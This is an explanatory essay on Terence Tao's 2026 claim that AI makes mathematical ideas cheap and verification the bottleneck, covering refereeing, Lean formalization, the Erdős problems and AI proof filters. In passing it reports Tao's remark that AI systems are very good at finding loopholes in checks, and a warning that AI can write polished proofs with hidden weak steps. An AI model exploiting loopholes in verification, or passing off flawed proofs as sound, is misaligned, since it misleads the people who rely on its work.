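# Terence Tao's March 2026 claim that AI makes ideas cheap and verification the bottleneck in mathematics

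## How does a mathematical idea become an accepted result?

Mathematicians accept a statement once other mathematicians have checked its proof and agree that it works. In March 2026 Terence Tao said that AI had reduced the effort of coming up with ideas almost to zero, and that progress now depended on checking and evaluating them. Whether he was right depends partly on where ideas came from before mathematicians used AI, who checked them and how long the whole process took.

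Tao has been a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, since 1999, according to the Simons Foundation's *Terence Tao, Ph.D*. In 2006 he won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, for work in four fields, according to MacTutor's *Terence Chi-Shen Tao*. He was also an early adopter of AI tools and of Lean, a program for checking proofs. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes a 2014 panel where he predicted, to general disbelief, that computers might one day check papers in place of human referees. Even a critic of his enthusiasm for machines, in Silicon Reckoner's *Terence Tao on Machine-Assisted Proofs*, thinks the usual comparison with Mozart understates his influence.

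### From a question to a lecture course

Marton's conjecture is a useful example because Tao helped prove it and most stages of its history can be dated. (A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved.) It grew out of a question about addition. If you add every pair of numbers in a set and count the different sums, ten random numbers give about 50. The even numbers from 2 to 20 give only 19, because many pairs have the same sum (10 + 12, 8 + 14 and 6 + 16 all make 22). According to Quanta Magazine's *‘A-Team’ of Math Proves a Critical Link Between Addition and Sets* (2023), Gregory Freiman began to study in the 1960s what a set must look like if it has unusually few sums. He proved that such a set sits inside a larger, very regular one. But his proof was so hard to follow that, as the mathematician Timothy Gowers said, "nobody really was absolutely sure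 that it was correct". This limited its influence until Imre Ruzsa found a cleaner argument in the 1990s.

Katalin Marton, a Hungarian mathematician, then changed the question, and Ruzsa published her version in 1999 with full credit to her. The case that matters here concerns strings of 0s and 1s of a fixed length, added place by place with the rule that 1 + 1 = 0. A subgroup is a collection of these strings in which the sum of any two members is also a member, and a coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup. Suppose that adding pairs of members of a set A produces at most K times as many different strings as A has members. Marton conjectured that at most 2Kᶜ cosets of one subgroup no bigger than A will always cover A, where the exponent C is the same for every set. Ruzsa could prove this only with a far larger number in place of 2Kᶜ, which for K = 10 has more than 3,000 digits.

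In the early 2000s Gowers had the idea of altering A little by little until it became a subgroup, while keeping it close to the original. This worked in some cases and failed in others. He shared the plan with colleagues, but for a long time nobody could complete it, and the field moved on. Tom Sanders got very close by another route in 2012. In 2019 the MIT course page for Zhao's *Lecture 24* still described the conjecture as "a central open problem".

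In 2023 Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Tao tried replacing sets with random variables and measuring their information, or entropy, where earlier work had counted the sets' members. They were 37 pages into the collaboration before they thought of returning to Gowers's old plan. The plan worked with random variables, and they brought Gowers into the project.

*On a Conjecture of Marton* (Gowers, Green and colleagues, 2023) starts from a pair of random variables that represent the set A and gives every other pair a score. The score is the distance between the pair's two members, measured by entropy, plus a penalty for moving away from the starting pair. Most of the paper shows that for any pair with a positive distance, another pair has a lower score. Some pair must have the lowest score, so its distance must be zero. A distance of zero forces both variables to be spread evenly over cosets of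 a single subgroup, and the penalty ensures that this subgroup is still related to A. The argument gives an exponent of C = 12, which means two trillion cosets for K = 10.

Turning the outline into a paper took a few months because all four authors had other work. On November 9, 2023, they posted it as a preprint, a paper put online before any journal has judged it, in mathematics usually on the server arXiv. Four readers sent comments and corrections. Within a month, before the authors had submitted the paper to a journal, volunteers had checked the proof by computer. By April 2024, *Improved Exponent for Marton's Conjecture in $\mathbb{F}_2^n$* (Liao, 2024) had refined the argument and lowered the exponent from 12 to 9.

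The *Annals of Mathematics* published the paper in 2025. A gap of more than a year between preprint and journal is normal in mathematics, and longer than in other disciplines. Refereeing takes up much of that time. At one general journal, papers took 265 days from submission to acceptance in 2025, down from 321 in 2023, according to the London Mathematical Society's *BLMS and JLMS*. The last stage is explaining the result to others. Briët's *On the resolution of Marton’s conjecture from additive combinatorics* sets out the history and the proof for other mathematicians, and early in 2025 Green was teaching the result to master's students, according to the University of Oxford's page for *C3.10 Additive Combinatorics (2024-25)*. That is quick, and it helped that Green had co-written the paper. A result usually takes longer to reach a printed textbook.

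About 24 years passed between the published conjecture and its proof. For most of that time, mathematicians lacked an idea, or at least the setting in which an old idea would work. Checking the proof took far less time. But this example makes the system look better than it usually is, because four prominent authors and a famous problem attract readers immediately, and most papers don't find readers that quickly.

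### What counts as a proof

A proof is an argument that leads from facts already accepted to the statement in question, each step following from the ones before. Mathematicians mostly agree on whether a proof is correct because a proof, unlike an experiment, comes with everything needed to repeat it. A mathematician who doubts a step can work through it, or ask the author to break it into smaller steps until no doubt remains. Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, interviewed 95 editors and publishers of mathematics journals and found that they regard correctness as close to objective. One editor was willing to ask an author to suggest someone who could vouch for the proof, which would be unthinkable for a judgement of importance.

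Mathematicians write published proofs in ordinary prose, with formulas, for readers who know the field. They deliberately leave out steps that these readers can fill in, because a proof with every step written down would be too long to take in, and the routine steps would obscure the idea. This is why proofs contain phrases like "it is easy to see that" and "it is obvious that", though even an expert may need time to check a step described this way.

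The drawback is that what the author left out can contain a mistake. Mathematicians may also fail to agree on whether the omitted parts are right, at least for a while. Greiffenhagen heard from an editor who could not get anyone to give an opinion on a certain paper. The editor learned at a party that specialists doubted the result but had not found the mistake. In such a case, neither the author nor the doubters can convince the other side.

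### What a referee does

A referee is an expert, usually unpaid, whom a journal asks to check and judge a paper. Most mathematics papers get one referee. Greiffenhagen's interviewees said refereeing a paper takes eight to ten hours on average, though one said 50 hours was not unusual and another remembered spending six weeks on nothing else.

Most referees use that time to work out the structure of the argument, find where the difficulty must lie, and concentrate there, rather than to read line by line. One described opening a 70-page paper at page 37 because he had thought about the problem himself and knew that "the action" had to be there. Referees also read more carefully where something looks wrong, such as a result that seems too strong for its methods or a sudden drop in detail.

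Referees largely take on trust what they don't check themselves. They will probably accept a step that uses a standard technique in a standard way. They trust an author with a good record more than a recent PhD, but only in the area where the author earned that record. Hardly anyone rechecks the earlier papers that a new one builds on. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) call this knowledge by testimony, and ask how it fits with the special certainty that people ascribe to mathematics.

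Referees seldom find an outright error that invalidates a result. Far more often they report a gap, a place where they cannot see how one line leads to the next. The author can usually fill it, but sometimes the gap reflects a mistake in the argument. When Andrew Wiles submitted his proof of Fermat's last theorem, the referee Nick Katz sent him many questions that he answered easily, until one exposed a fundamental flaw. Katz had sat through Wiles's lectures on the same material without noticing the flaw.

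Editors know that publication does not guarantee that a proof is correct. One editor said refereeing adds "a bit of certainty", and most of the rest comes later, as mathematicians use the result. They tend to discover mistakes when they try to build on a theorem or prove it another way, and the author is often the one who finds the error. A theorem that many people have used for years without trouble is about as safe as a traditional proof can make it, but mistakes in a paper nobody uses may remain indefinitely.

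### Proof assistants

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof, even the obvious ones. The proof must be written in a formal language, which is precise enough for a computer to process. Mathematicians have used these programs for different reasons. According to a review of a recent book on the subject (Computational Complexity, 2026), Tom Hales wanted to convince the world of his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, while Peter Scholze wanted to be sure that a theorem of his own was correct.

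Lean is the proof assistant that appears most often in recent work on AI and mathematics. It is also a programming language, so a Lean proof is code. An author can write "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing step, and the proof is finished when no sorrys remain. In Lean's early years, proofs written for one version could break in the next, and volunteers had to keep repairing them.

Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Its contributors have written definitions and theorems that anyone can use, so a new project does not have to start from the properties of whole numbers. If a proof needs something that Mathlib lacks, someone has to add it first.

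Formalization means rewriting a statement and its proof in such a language. For Marton's conjecture, Tao and his collaborators first made a blueprint, a plan that divides the proof into small pieces and records which depend on which. About 25 volunteers then each took one or more pieces. According to the online magazine Plus, they included mathematicians, computer scientists and people who simply liked puzzles. They finished in three weeks and found only a few very minor typos in the paper. By Tao's account, the interesting parts were fairly easy to formalize, and the technical "obvious" steps took longest. His own first attempts show how much prose proofs omit. Tao (2023) needed 200 lines of Lean for a proof that fills less than a page in the paper, and about 50 of those lines were for a remark he had treated as a routine calculus exercise. Six days later, Tao (2023) reported that another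 argument had taken him about an hour per line of proof.

Autoformalization is formalization done by an AI system. *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) describes an example. In early 2024, Sidharth Hariharan and Maryna Viazovska began to formalize Viazovska's theorem on the best way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. A team worked on it for almost two years, and in early 2026 the company Math Inc. used its AI system Gauss to complete the formal proof. Gauss relied on the team's plan and groundwork, but then formalized the related theorem in 24 dimensions without further input from them.

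### Correct, to the point, and worth having

Verification means establishing that a proof is correct, which is one of the things people may have in mind when they ask whether a proof is any good. The Lean project verified the proof of Marton's conjecture within a month.

They may also want to know whether it proves what was asked. Marton made her conjecture for all groups, a large family of number-like systems, but the 2023 paper covers only strings of 0s and 1s. The paper states this restriction plainly, but a careless reader of the headline could miss it. Translation into code raises the same issue on a smaller scale. The Lean version of *On a conjecture of Marton* requires the set A to have at least one member, a condition absent from the paper's wording. Without it the theorem would be false, since no subgroup is as small as an empty set. The difference is harmless, but only someone who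 reads both versions can tell. Specialists sometimes argue more about what a theorem demonstrates than about whether it is correct. Greiffenhagen cites a study of one such dispute, over a theorem in fuzzy logic.

Assessment means judging whether a result is worth having, and top journals now do it before anyone checks the proof. An editor asks a senior mathematician for what *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) calls a quick opinion on whether the paper would matter if everything in it were right. One editor expects this to take one to five minutes. A referee, often someone younger, starts the days of technical checking only if the opinion is favourable. Another editor says that most rejected papers fail because they are not interesting enough, not because they contain mistakes.

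A proof can be correct and to the point and still add little. Nobody doubted Viazovska's theorem before Gauss finished the formal proof, so Avigad calls the formalization, on its own, "close to worthless". The team had wanted to understand the argument better and leave code that others could build on, but AI-generated proofs tend to be long-winded and useful for only one purpose. Math Inc. has since promised to help the team clean up the code.

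## What did Tao say in March 2026?

Tao's claim was about science in general, not only mathematics. He made it while discussing how astronomers worked out the motion of the planets, in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Terence Tao* on March 20, 2026. Tao had also talked about verification at a meeting in Los Angeles on March 4, and in a social media thread on March 18 he had compared AI to the car. These remarks overlap but don't all make the same point.

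### Kepler's guesses and Brahe's data

Patel asked Tao to retell how Johannes Kepler found the laws of planetary motion. Astronomers then knew of six planets, with five gaps between their orbits, and there are exactly five Platonic solids, the perfectly regular shapes such as the cube. Kepler started from the theory, which he thought beautiful, that one solid fits into each gap. To test it he needed good measurements, and only Tycho Brahe had them. Brahe, a wealthy Danish astronomer, had recorded the positions of the planets with the naked eye for decades. He shared only a little of the data at a time, so in Tao's telling Kepler eventually stole it. The theory was off by about 10 percent. Kepler tried for years to rescue it before he worked out that the planets move in ellipses.

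Patel suggested that Kepler was "a high-temperature LLM". An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and a high temperature setting makes its output more random. Kepler tried one odd relationship after another for twenty years, including some between planets and musical notes, and a few of his guesses turned out to be laws. Patel argued that AI systems could do the same if they had something like Brahe's data to check their guesses against.

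Tao agreed, but he put more emphasis on verification. He said people celebrate the moment someone has an idea, but science has about a dozen steps, such as choosing a good problem, collecting data, testing the hypothesis and explaining the result. Without an equal amount of verification, ideas are just "slop", the usual word for worthless AI output. Brahe's measurements were ten times more precise than any before them, and Kepler could not have got his results without that precision.

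Tao then said he wasn't sure that coming up with hypotheses was still the bottleneck, because scientists now often collect a huge dataset first and look for patterns in it afterwards. At this point he was talking about big data rather than AI.

He also described a check that misled people. Kepler's third law, which relates the length of a planet's year to its distance from the sun, rested on only six data points. Johann Bode later fitted another formula to the planets' distances, and it predicted a planet between Mars and Jupiter. Uranus fitted the formula when astronomers discovered it, and so did Ceres, which they found in the gap. But Neptune, discovered later, was nowhere near the predicted distance. Two successful predictions had not been enough to tell a law from a coincidence. A correct proof can't fail this way, because no later discovery will make it wrong. The history that led Tao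 to his claim therefore fits physics or biology better than mathematics.

### Cheap ideas and high walls

Patel asked whether science was still short of discoveries like Kepler's third law. Tao answered that "AI has driven the cost of idea generation down to almost zero", much as the internet had done for communication. He called this amazing, but said it "doesn't create abundance by itself". He didn't explain the comparison further, but presumably he meant that people can now send any number of messages for free, yet have no more time to read them than before. Similarly, they can now generate thousands of theories about one scientific problem, but someone still has to find out which are any good.

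Tao said that amateurs had their own theories of the universe long before AI, most of them worth very little, and that scientists relied on peer review to filter these out and pick the ideas worth testing. But AI can produce possible explanations on a massive scale, some good and many terrible. Tao said, without giving figures, that human reviewers were already overwhelmed and that many journals were reporting a flood of AI-generated submissions.

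He named three tasks that now have to catch up: verification, validation, and assessing which ideas move a subject forward and which are dead ends. He did not say how verification differs from validation, but earlier in the interview he used "validate" for what a scientist does after proposing a hypothesis. By validation he therefore probably meant testing hypotheses against data, which pure mathematicians seldom do. He went on, "That's not something we know how to do at scale." Scientists can debate a single paper and reach a consensus in a few years, but they can't do this for a thousand papers a day.

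It is unclear whether "that" means all three tasks or only the assessment of ideas, and the difference is large for mathematics. Lean can check a formalized proof without debate, whereas a consensus that takes years sounds more like how scientists decide whether an idea is important.

Patel then asked how anyone would notice a great unifying concept among millions of AI-written papers. Tao said that an idea's importance is judged largely by the test of time. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, was a niche subject for years before it produced much. Copernicus put the sun at the centre of the solar system, but his model predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's until Kepler improved it. Anyone who judged the two models on accuracy before then would have picked the wrong one. Other ideas succeed because people happen to adopt them. Counting in tens, for example,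 is useful mainly because everyone else does it.

If an idea's value depends on what people later do with it, nobody can grade it properly when it first appears. Tao concluded that developers may never be able to train an AI system to make this judgement in the way they train it on narrower problems.

Tao suggested that researchers could look for traces that real progress might leave in citations or in how often speakers mention an idea at conferences. He would also like a semi-formal language for judging conjectures and strategies, which would do for them some of what Lean does for proofs. One such conjecture came from Carl Friedrich Gauss, who counted prime numbers, saw how quickly they thin out, and guessed a formula he could not prove. Mathematicians have some methods for working out how much confidence such evidence deserves, but the answer depends on assumptions they have to choose.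 Tao called the new language more of a wish than a plan, and added that it would need to be free of loopholes because AI systems are very good at finding them.

### What he meant by verification

At the March 4 meeting, Tao had already used "verification" to mean more than checking whether a proof is correct. He was speaking with Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, at UCLA's Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics (IPAM). They discussed First Proof, a February experiment in which several well-known mathematicians posted ten problems from their own research that they had solved but not published. People with AI tools had about a week to try them.

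Tao said there had been "a definite verification bottleneck" in First Proof, according to the transcript in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026). People had used AI to generate a lot of proofs. Some were terrible, some were quite good, and a couple took a different route from the official solutions, but nobody had an effective way to evaluate how novel and interesting each proof was. Correctness was difficult to check too. When the problems came out, Tao (2026) had written on Mathstodon, a social network for mathematicians, that they were so technical that anyone outside the field would struggle to verify an AI system's answer.

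He also said at IPAM that the amount of AI people can use before the output becomes slop is roughly proportional to how strict their verification is. He therefore expected fast progress in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, because its proofs are relatively easy to formalize. He also expected it in problems where the task is to find an object with certain properties, because the object is easy to check once found. A good definition or an overarching theory is much harder to check. If AI proposes a hundred strategies for a problem, only a human expert can give an informed opinion on them.

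Tao said that other huge bottlenecks would remain "even if AI drives the cost of creating solutions down to zero". This was a hypothetical about solutions. In the interview, he said that such a drop had already happened, but only for ideas, which is an easier claim to defend.

In OpenAI's own account of the meeting, *Terence Tao*, Nicholson (2026) reported that Tao now considered AI "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics because it saved more time than it wasted. OpenAI has an interest in that message, but Nicholson also passed on a warning that AI can write a polished-looking argument with a hidden weak step. Tao's answer was to check proofs with Lean. The warning is especially relevant to referees, who read most closely where something looks wrong and will find fewer such places in a proof that is smoothly written throughout.

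### Four propositions

Tao's answer to Patel contains four propositions, and it is possible to accept some of them without the others:

1. Ideas are nearly free.
2. People produce more of them than anyone can check.
3. Nobody yet knows how to do the checking at scale.
4. Scientific institutions have to change.

Tao's claim that AI makes ideas cheap holds only if every candidate counts as an idea, good or bad. He did not think AI had done the same for good ideas. Later in the interview he said that when standard techniques leave a hole in an argument, AI can suggest random ways to fill it, but pursuing them often wastes more time than it saves. He had written on Mathstodon on February 23 that a bad idea can impede progress for the same reason, so mathematicians should care about the proportion of good ideas as well as their number.

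AI could make ideas easy to generate without leaving people more to check than they can handle. People may keep most of what AI generates to themselves, or use other AI tools to filter out the worst of it before sharing the rest. Journals' submission figures and refereeing times could help show whether there is too much to check.

Tao said at IPAM that mathematics has the best chance of a high level of automation because its standard for proofs is so strict, but he limited this to proving things that mathematicians have already specified. If autoformalization becomes cheap and reliable, checking whether proofs are correct could keep up with the supply, but his remarks on the test of time suggest that judging their importance could not.

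The call for new institutions needs a further argument, because a journal with too many submissions could keep the old system and limit how many each author sends, or charge for them. Tao's reason for going further was that AI can work on a very large number of problems at once, while science concentrates on a few deep ones because that is what human experts are good at. Limits and fees would not make use of this ability.

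### What AI could do at the time

In March 2026, Tao described AI in much more modest terms than "almost zero" suggests. His main evidence came from the Erdős problems, more than a thousand questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed. A public website collects them, and people often use them to test AI systems.

Patel said that AI programs had solved fifty of about 1,100 problems. Tao said that people had solved fifty-odd with AI assistance and that some 600 remained. Even that slightly overstates AI's role. On February 11 Tao had written that the site had marked nearly 50 more problems as solved in about two months, some by humans, some by AI, and some by both together. At IPAM he estimated that AI tools had solved 20 or 30 with fairly little human supervision. So fifty seems to be the total number solved in the whole period, and AI working largely alone solved perhaps half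 of them.

Almost all the problems AI solved had hardly any literature. Erdős had mentioned them once or twice, and perhaps a few people had tried them casually and given up. A typical solution combined an obscure technique with some other known result.

Then the solutions nearly stopped. In his February post Tao gave three possible reasons: the media had lost interest, the easy problems were gone, or First Proof was taking up everyone's attention. By the time of the interview he favoured the second reason, the only one related to the limits of AI, and he had better evidence for it. He knew of three attempts to run leading AI models on every problem on the site. These produced minor observations and a few solutions that were already in the literature, but no new solution by AI alone.

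Tao said that in systematic studies, an AI tool solves any given problem perhaps 1 or 2 percent of the time. Social media shows mostly the successes, so people who try the same tool on their own favourite problem are likely to be disappointed. The low success rate is also relevant to his claim that verification is the bottleneck, because someone has to deal with the failures too.

Tao compared the tools to machines that can jump two metres into the air, in the dark, among cliffs of unknown height. They sometimes reach the top of a low wall that nobody had climbed, but they can't jump partway, hold on, pull others up and jump again from there. Mathematicians working together do this all the time when they test a strategy, see where it fails and change it. An AI model kept no record of its last attempt once the user started a new session. Tao summed up by saying that AI is good at breadth and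 human experts are good at depth. He wanted AI to survey whole fields and make the easy observations, and experts to work on the difficult parts that were left.

Tao's own work had changed less than he might have expected. His papers now contained more code and pictures and drew on a deeper search of the literature. He said a paper like this would take him five times as long without AI, but without AI he would not have written it that way. A plot that now took minutes used to take hours, so he would have left it out and described it in words. For a paper like the ones he wrote in 2020, AI would not save much time, because he still solved the hardest part with pen and paper. AI had made his papers "richer and broader", he said, but not necessarily deeper. This agrees with his remark at IPAM that AI saves more time than it wastes, as long as the savings are in secondary tasks. It also limits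 his claim, because if AI had made the ideas he needed most very easy to get, the core of his work should have become faster.

These views soon went out of date. Later that spring, in a talk at a Stanford conference (*Terry Tao — New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*), Tao said that progress on the Erdős problems had picked up again and that the release of GPT-5.5 was a big factor. By October, he was writing in *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026) that people could solve many open problems once thought difficult, increasingly often without special expertise.

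### Cars in a city built for walking

On March 18, Tao posted a five-part thread on Mathstodon. In the first post, he compared the effect of AI and formalization on mathematics with the effect of the car on cities. Old streets were narrow and suited people, horses and carriages. Cars were faster, but they clogged the streets and crowded out pedestrians. Cities then built roads for motor vehicles only, which made long journeys quick but also brought sprawl, traffic jams and unwalkable neighbourhoods. Faster or more efficient cars did not solve these problems, and neither did bulldozing the old roads. Drivers and pedestrians could share a city only with careful planning and traffic rules.

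In mathematics, the narrow streets stand for journals, conferences, mentoring and citations, according to The Decoder, an AI news site that summarized the thread in *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*. Human proofs are slow to produce, but they have valuable by-products. The people working on them become better mathematicians, get to know the subject, notice new questions and record instructive dead ends. Gowers's plan for Marton's conjecture was one such dead end until 2023.

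An AI-assisted proof can go straight from the hypothesis to the result, and it usually lacks the account journals expect of how the author got there. Tao thought training AI to write publishable papers was like refitting cars for streets made for walking.

He had made a similar point at IPAM, comparing a hike to a waterfall with a helicopter ride there. Hikers may see wildlife, talk to other hikers or spot an even nicer place to visit another day, while people who fly in get only the photograph. Nobody used to list these benefits as reasons for the trip, because everyone who went on foot got them anyway.

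Tao proposed building new, machine-friendly infrastructure alongside the old. It would include large collections of challenge problems, with proof assistants to check the answers. At IPAM he had imagined mathematicians publishing a hundred questions they wanted answered, of which an AI system might solve 10 percent and a high school student another 5 percent. The infrastructure would also include a library of rough, automatically generated proofs for people to improve. He also proposed a discipline of "AI planning", modelled on urban planning, to keep mathematics "walkable".

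The thread's argument would hold even if verification took no effort. A proof assistant could confirm every proof in the library of rough proofs, and people would still not have learned what they would have learned by finding the proofs themselves. Tao also considered what people might lose outside mathematics. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, March 27, 2026) discusses the philosophical questions that AI raises, including the threat to the livelihoods of the skilled people it appears to replace.

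The comparison with traffic works best where AI and people compete for the same thing. Cars hold up pedestrians because they share a street, and AI-generated proofs hold up mathematicians only where both need the same referees, journals or volunteers. In his Stanford talk, Tao compared two websites. The forum for the Erdős problems welcomes certain kinds of AI contribution and had become congested. MathOverflow, where mathematicians ask each other research questions, restricts AI much more tightly. It had avoided the congestion but missed most of the help AI could offer.

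The Decoder's article, published on March 22, combined the thread and the interview. The headline, about cheap ideas and verification, comes from the interview, while most of the text is about the thread. By The Decoder's own summary, the thread was mainly about the by-products that mathematicians lose when they no longer find the proofs themselves. Readers of the article could still easily conclude that Tao wanted machine-friendly infrastructure because verification had become the bottleneck. The interview partly supports this reading, since Tao told Patel that science must change its structures to sort good ideas from bad.

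The Decoder also opens its article with its own comment that the car analogy could apply just as well to other fields, "including coding". Tao talked briefly with Patel about maintaining AI-written software, but he did not say that verification had become the bottleneck there.

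## Why would cheap ideas make checking the limiting step?

When work passes through several steps, the slowest step limits how much gets finished. Suppose 120 papers a month arrive at a group of journals whose referees can handle 100. The backlog grows by 20 papers a month, reaching 240 after a year. If 240 papers a month arrive instead, the backlog after a year is 1,680 and a new submission waits almost 17 months. The referees still finish 100 papers a month.

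These figures are invented, and a real queue would not grow like this for long, because authors give up, editors reject papers unread and new referees join. But the example shows that faster generation stops helping once referees have no spare time. If only 80 papers a month had been arriving, extra papers would have meant extra results until arrivals reached 100.

Before AI, the number of claims produced could not differ much from the number experts could check, because the people who wrote papers also refereed them. A field that gained authors also gained referees. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) argue in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* that AI breaks this link. In their model, the number of claims that can be produced is the available budget divided by the cost of generating one claim. The number that experts can audit is their available hours divided by the hours per audit.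 AI keeps lowering the cost of a claim, but the number of specialists who can judge one in a narrow field barely changes over a few years.

The economist Herbert Simon made an older version of this argument in a 1971 essay, which Conversable Economist's *economics of information overload thoughts from herb simon* (2015) quotes at length. Simon wrote that whether a world has too many rabbits depends on how much lettuce it has. Information similarly uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the cost of information therefore falls on the recipient. The full cost of a newspaper, for example, includes the time spent reading it.

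Simon's argument was about attention, so it would apply even if every paper were correct. But nobody has to read everything. Simon's own last resort was to ignore information, as Gertrude Stein did when she sat with her back to the view. Mathematicians could ignore AI-generated papers in the same way. They would lose nothing if all the papers were bad but would miss a theorem each time one was good, so whether this is sensible depends on how many are good.

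### What a wrong proof costs

Suppose an expert needs 8 hours to check a candidate proof, roughly the average that Greiffenhagen's interviewees gave for refereeing a paper, and a share p of the candidates is correct. The expert must check 1/p candidates on average to find a correct one, which takes 8/p hours. That is 16 hours if half the candidates are correct and 400 hours if 2 percent are, with 392 of the 400 spent on incorrect proofs.

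The formula is crude because an expert can stop at the first fatal mistake but must follow a correct proof to the end. If wrong proofs took only 2 hours each, the 400 hours would fall to 106, which is still 13 times as long as checking the correct proof alone. Some wrong proofs also take longer to check than correct ones because the expert tries to repair them.

AI can also lower p itself. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, points out that producing a plausible paper used to take expertise and a lot of work, which acted as a rough filter. Tao similarly told Patel that, until recently, writing a paper took more time and effort than any other part of the job, so mathematicians wrote up a result only once the rest of the argument had held up. Authors who can produce a paper in minutes have less reason to check first. Ma doubts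 that better AI alone will solve the problem, because people who benefit from having many papers to their name can keep using a worse system.

Tao's figure of 1 or 2 percent is only a rough guide to p, because it is the share of problems that a tool solves, whereas p is the share of its answers that are correct. A tool that solved two problems out of 100 and gave up on the rest would have a success rate of 2 percent, but all its answers would be correct. A tool with the same success rate that tried each problem fifty times, and gave an answer every time, could have a p far below 2 percent.

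An average also hides large differences between problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports how a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did on 68 open conjectures from the Erdős problems, most of which it tried several times. It settled one conjecture in all six attempts. It failed in all 172 attempts on 56 others, so experts would not have found a correct proof among those attempts however long they spent checking.

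### What a filter changes

An automatic filter can throw out many wrong candidates before an expert sees them. Suppose it passes a share s of the correct candidates and a share q of the wrong ones. The share of correct proofs among those it passes is then

ps / (ps + (1 − p)q).

The table applies this to 1,000 invented candidates with p = 0.02 and s = 0.9, again at 8 hours per check.

| | Correct proofs reaching the expert | Wrong proofs reaching the expert | Expert hours | Hours per correct result |
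|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20 | 980 | 8,000 | 400 |
| Loose filter (q = 0.1) | 18 | 98 | 928 | about 52 |
| Strict filter (q = 0.001) | 18 | about 1 | about 152 | about 8.4 |

With the loose filter, about 15.5 percent of the proofs that reach the expert are correct. With the strict filter, about 95 percent are correct, so the expert spends almost no time on wrong ones. But the hours still grow with the number of correct proofs. If AI generates 10,000 candidates instead of 1,000, the strict filter passes 180 correct proofs, and the expert needs about 1,500 hours. Lean, the strictest filter mathematicians have, can reduce the hours per proof, but someone still has to understand each theorem and decide whether it matters.

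The smaller p is, the stricter the filter needs to be. If only one candidate in 10,000 is correct, even the filter with q = 0.001 passes about eleven wrong proofs for every correct one, and the time needed rises to 97 hours. Any AI system that keeps trying until something passes faces this danger, because every attempt is another chance for a wrong proof to pass.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, derive an equivalent formula. Because correct solutions to hard problems are rare, they want a filter that first loses very few of them and then rejects as many wrong ones as it can. They tested this with deliberately weak AI models to imitate problems that a model cannot reliably solve. On answers to research problems from First Proof, they allowed a filter to lose at most 5 percent of the correct solutions. Under that limit, asking one model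 repeatedly and counting its votes rejected 36 percent of the wrong answers, and their best version with the same model rejected 62 percent. On competition problems, that version rejected 90 percent. If p were 0.02, the 62 and 90 percent rejection rates would mean roughly 160 expert hours per correct proof for the research problems and 50 for the competition problems, so the filter was at best about as good as the loose one in the table.

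In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research system, on 700 Erdős problems listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). They could not have read every answer themselves, so they used the system's built-in checker as a filter, and it passed 212 answers. Of the 200 that mathematicians could grade, 137 were wrong and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those 63 addressed the question Erdős had meant to ask. If checking took 8 hours per answer, mathematicians would spend about 25 hours for each correct answer and 123 hours for each one that addressed the intended question.

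The team needed less expert time than that because mathematicians from other fields first cut the list to 27. The longest and hardest step was checking whether a solution already existed and whether the answer fitted the intended problem. A filter for correctness can't do either check. The 13 successes are just under 2 percent of 700, which fits Tao's figure. But *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating this as a success rate for proofs, since eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature.

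Simon argued that a new information system saves an organization attention only if it takes in more than it puts out, or "listens and thinks more than it speaks". Aletheia's checker passes this test, at least by number of answers. An AI referee that sent the editor a ten-page report on every submission would fail it.

### Why checking is usually easier than finding

A filter is useful only if judging a candidate takes less effort than producing a good one, which is usually the case. Someone looking for the factors of 8,051 may try dozens of numbers, but checking 83 and 97 takes only one multiplication. Someone looking for a proof has to search through many possible approaches, as Nie and colleagues explain, while a checker follows just one.

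The Jacobian conjecture is an extreme case. It concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The conjecture is that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the AI model Claude Fable. Its determinant is always −2, but it sends several points to the same place, so no map can undo it. The formula fits in a single social media post, according to *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* in Monash Lens. A reader can check it by differentiating some polynomials, working out one determinant and substituting a few points. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), an entry dated the day of the announcement, verifies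 it in the proof assistant Isabelle.

Few open problems can be checked this way. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the vast majority ask for a proof of a general statement, so there is no object to test. Even when a counterexample would settle the matter, a program that tests candidates can give an answer only if the conjecture is false, because a true conjecture has no counterexamples.

Checking an ordinary written proof also involves searching for a mistake that may not be there. Nie and colleagues measured how well an AI model separated good from bad, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging whether one specific proposed error was real and fatal. An error is therefore easier to confirm than to find. A correct proof takes the most work to check, because the search ends only when the reader has been through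 everything or decides to stop.

### Where the advantage shrinks

Many checks in a row can miss an error. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for more than 55 years. Leading AI models checked an early draft in twelve rounds and found no error. OSVerify, the system from Nie and colleagues' paper, then found one that affected three places. It also found mistakes in eleven OpenAI preprints that the company's internal review had missed, though the main conclusions held after revision.

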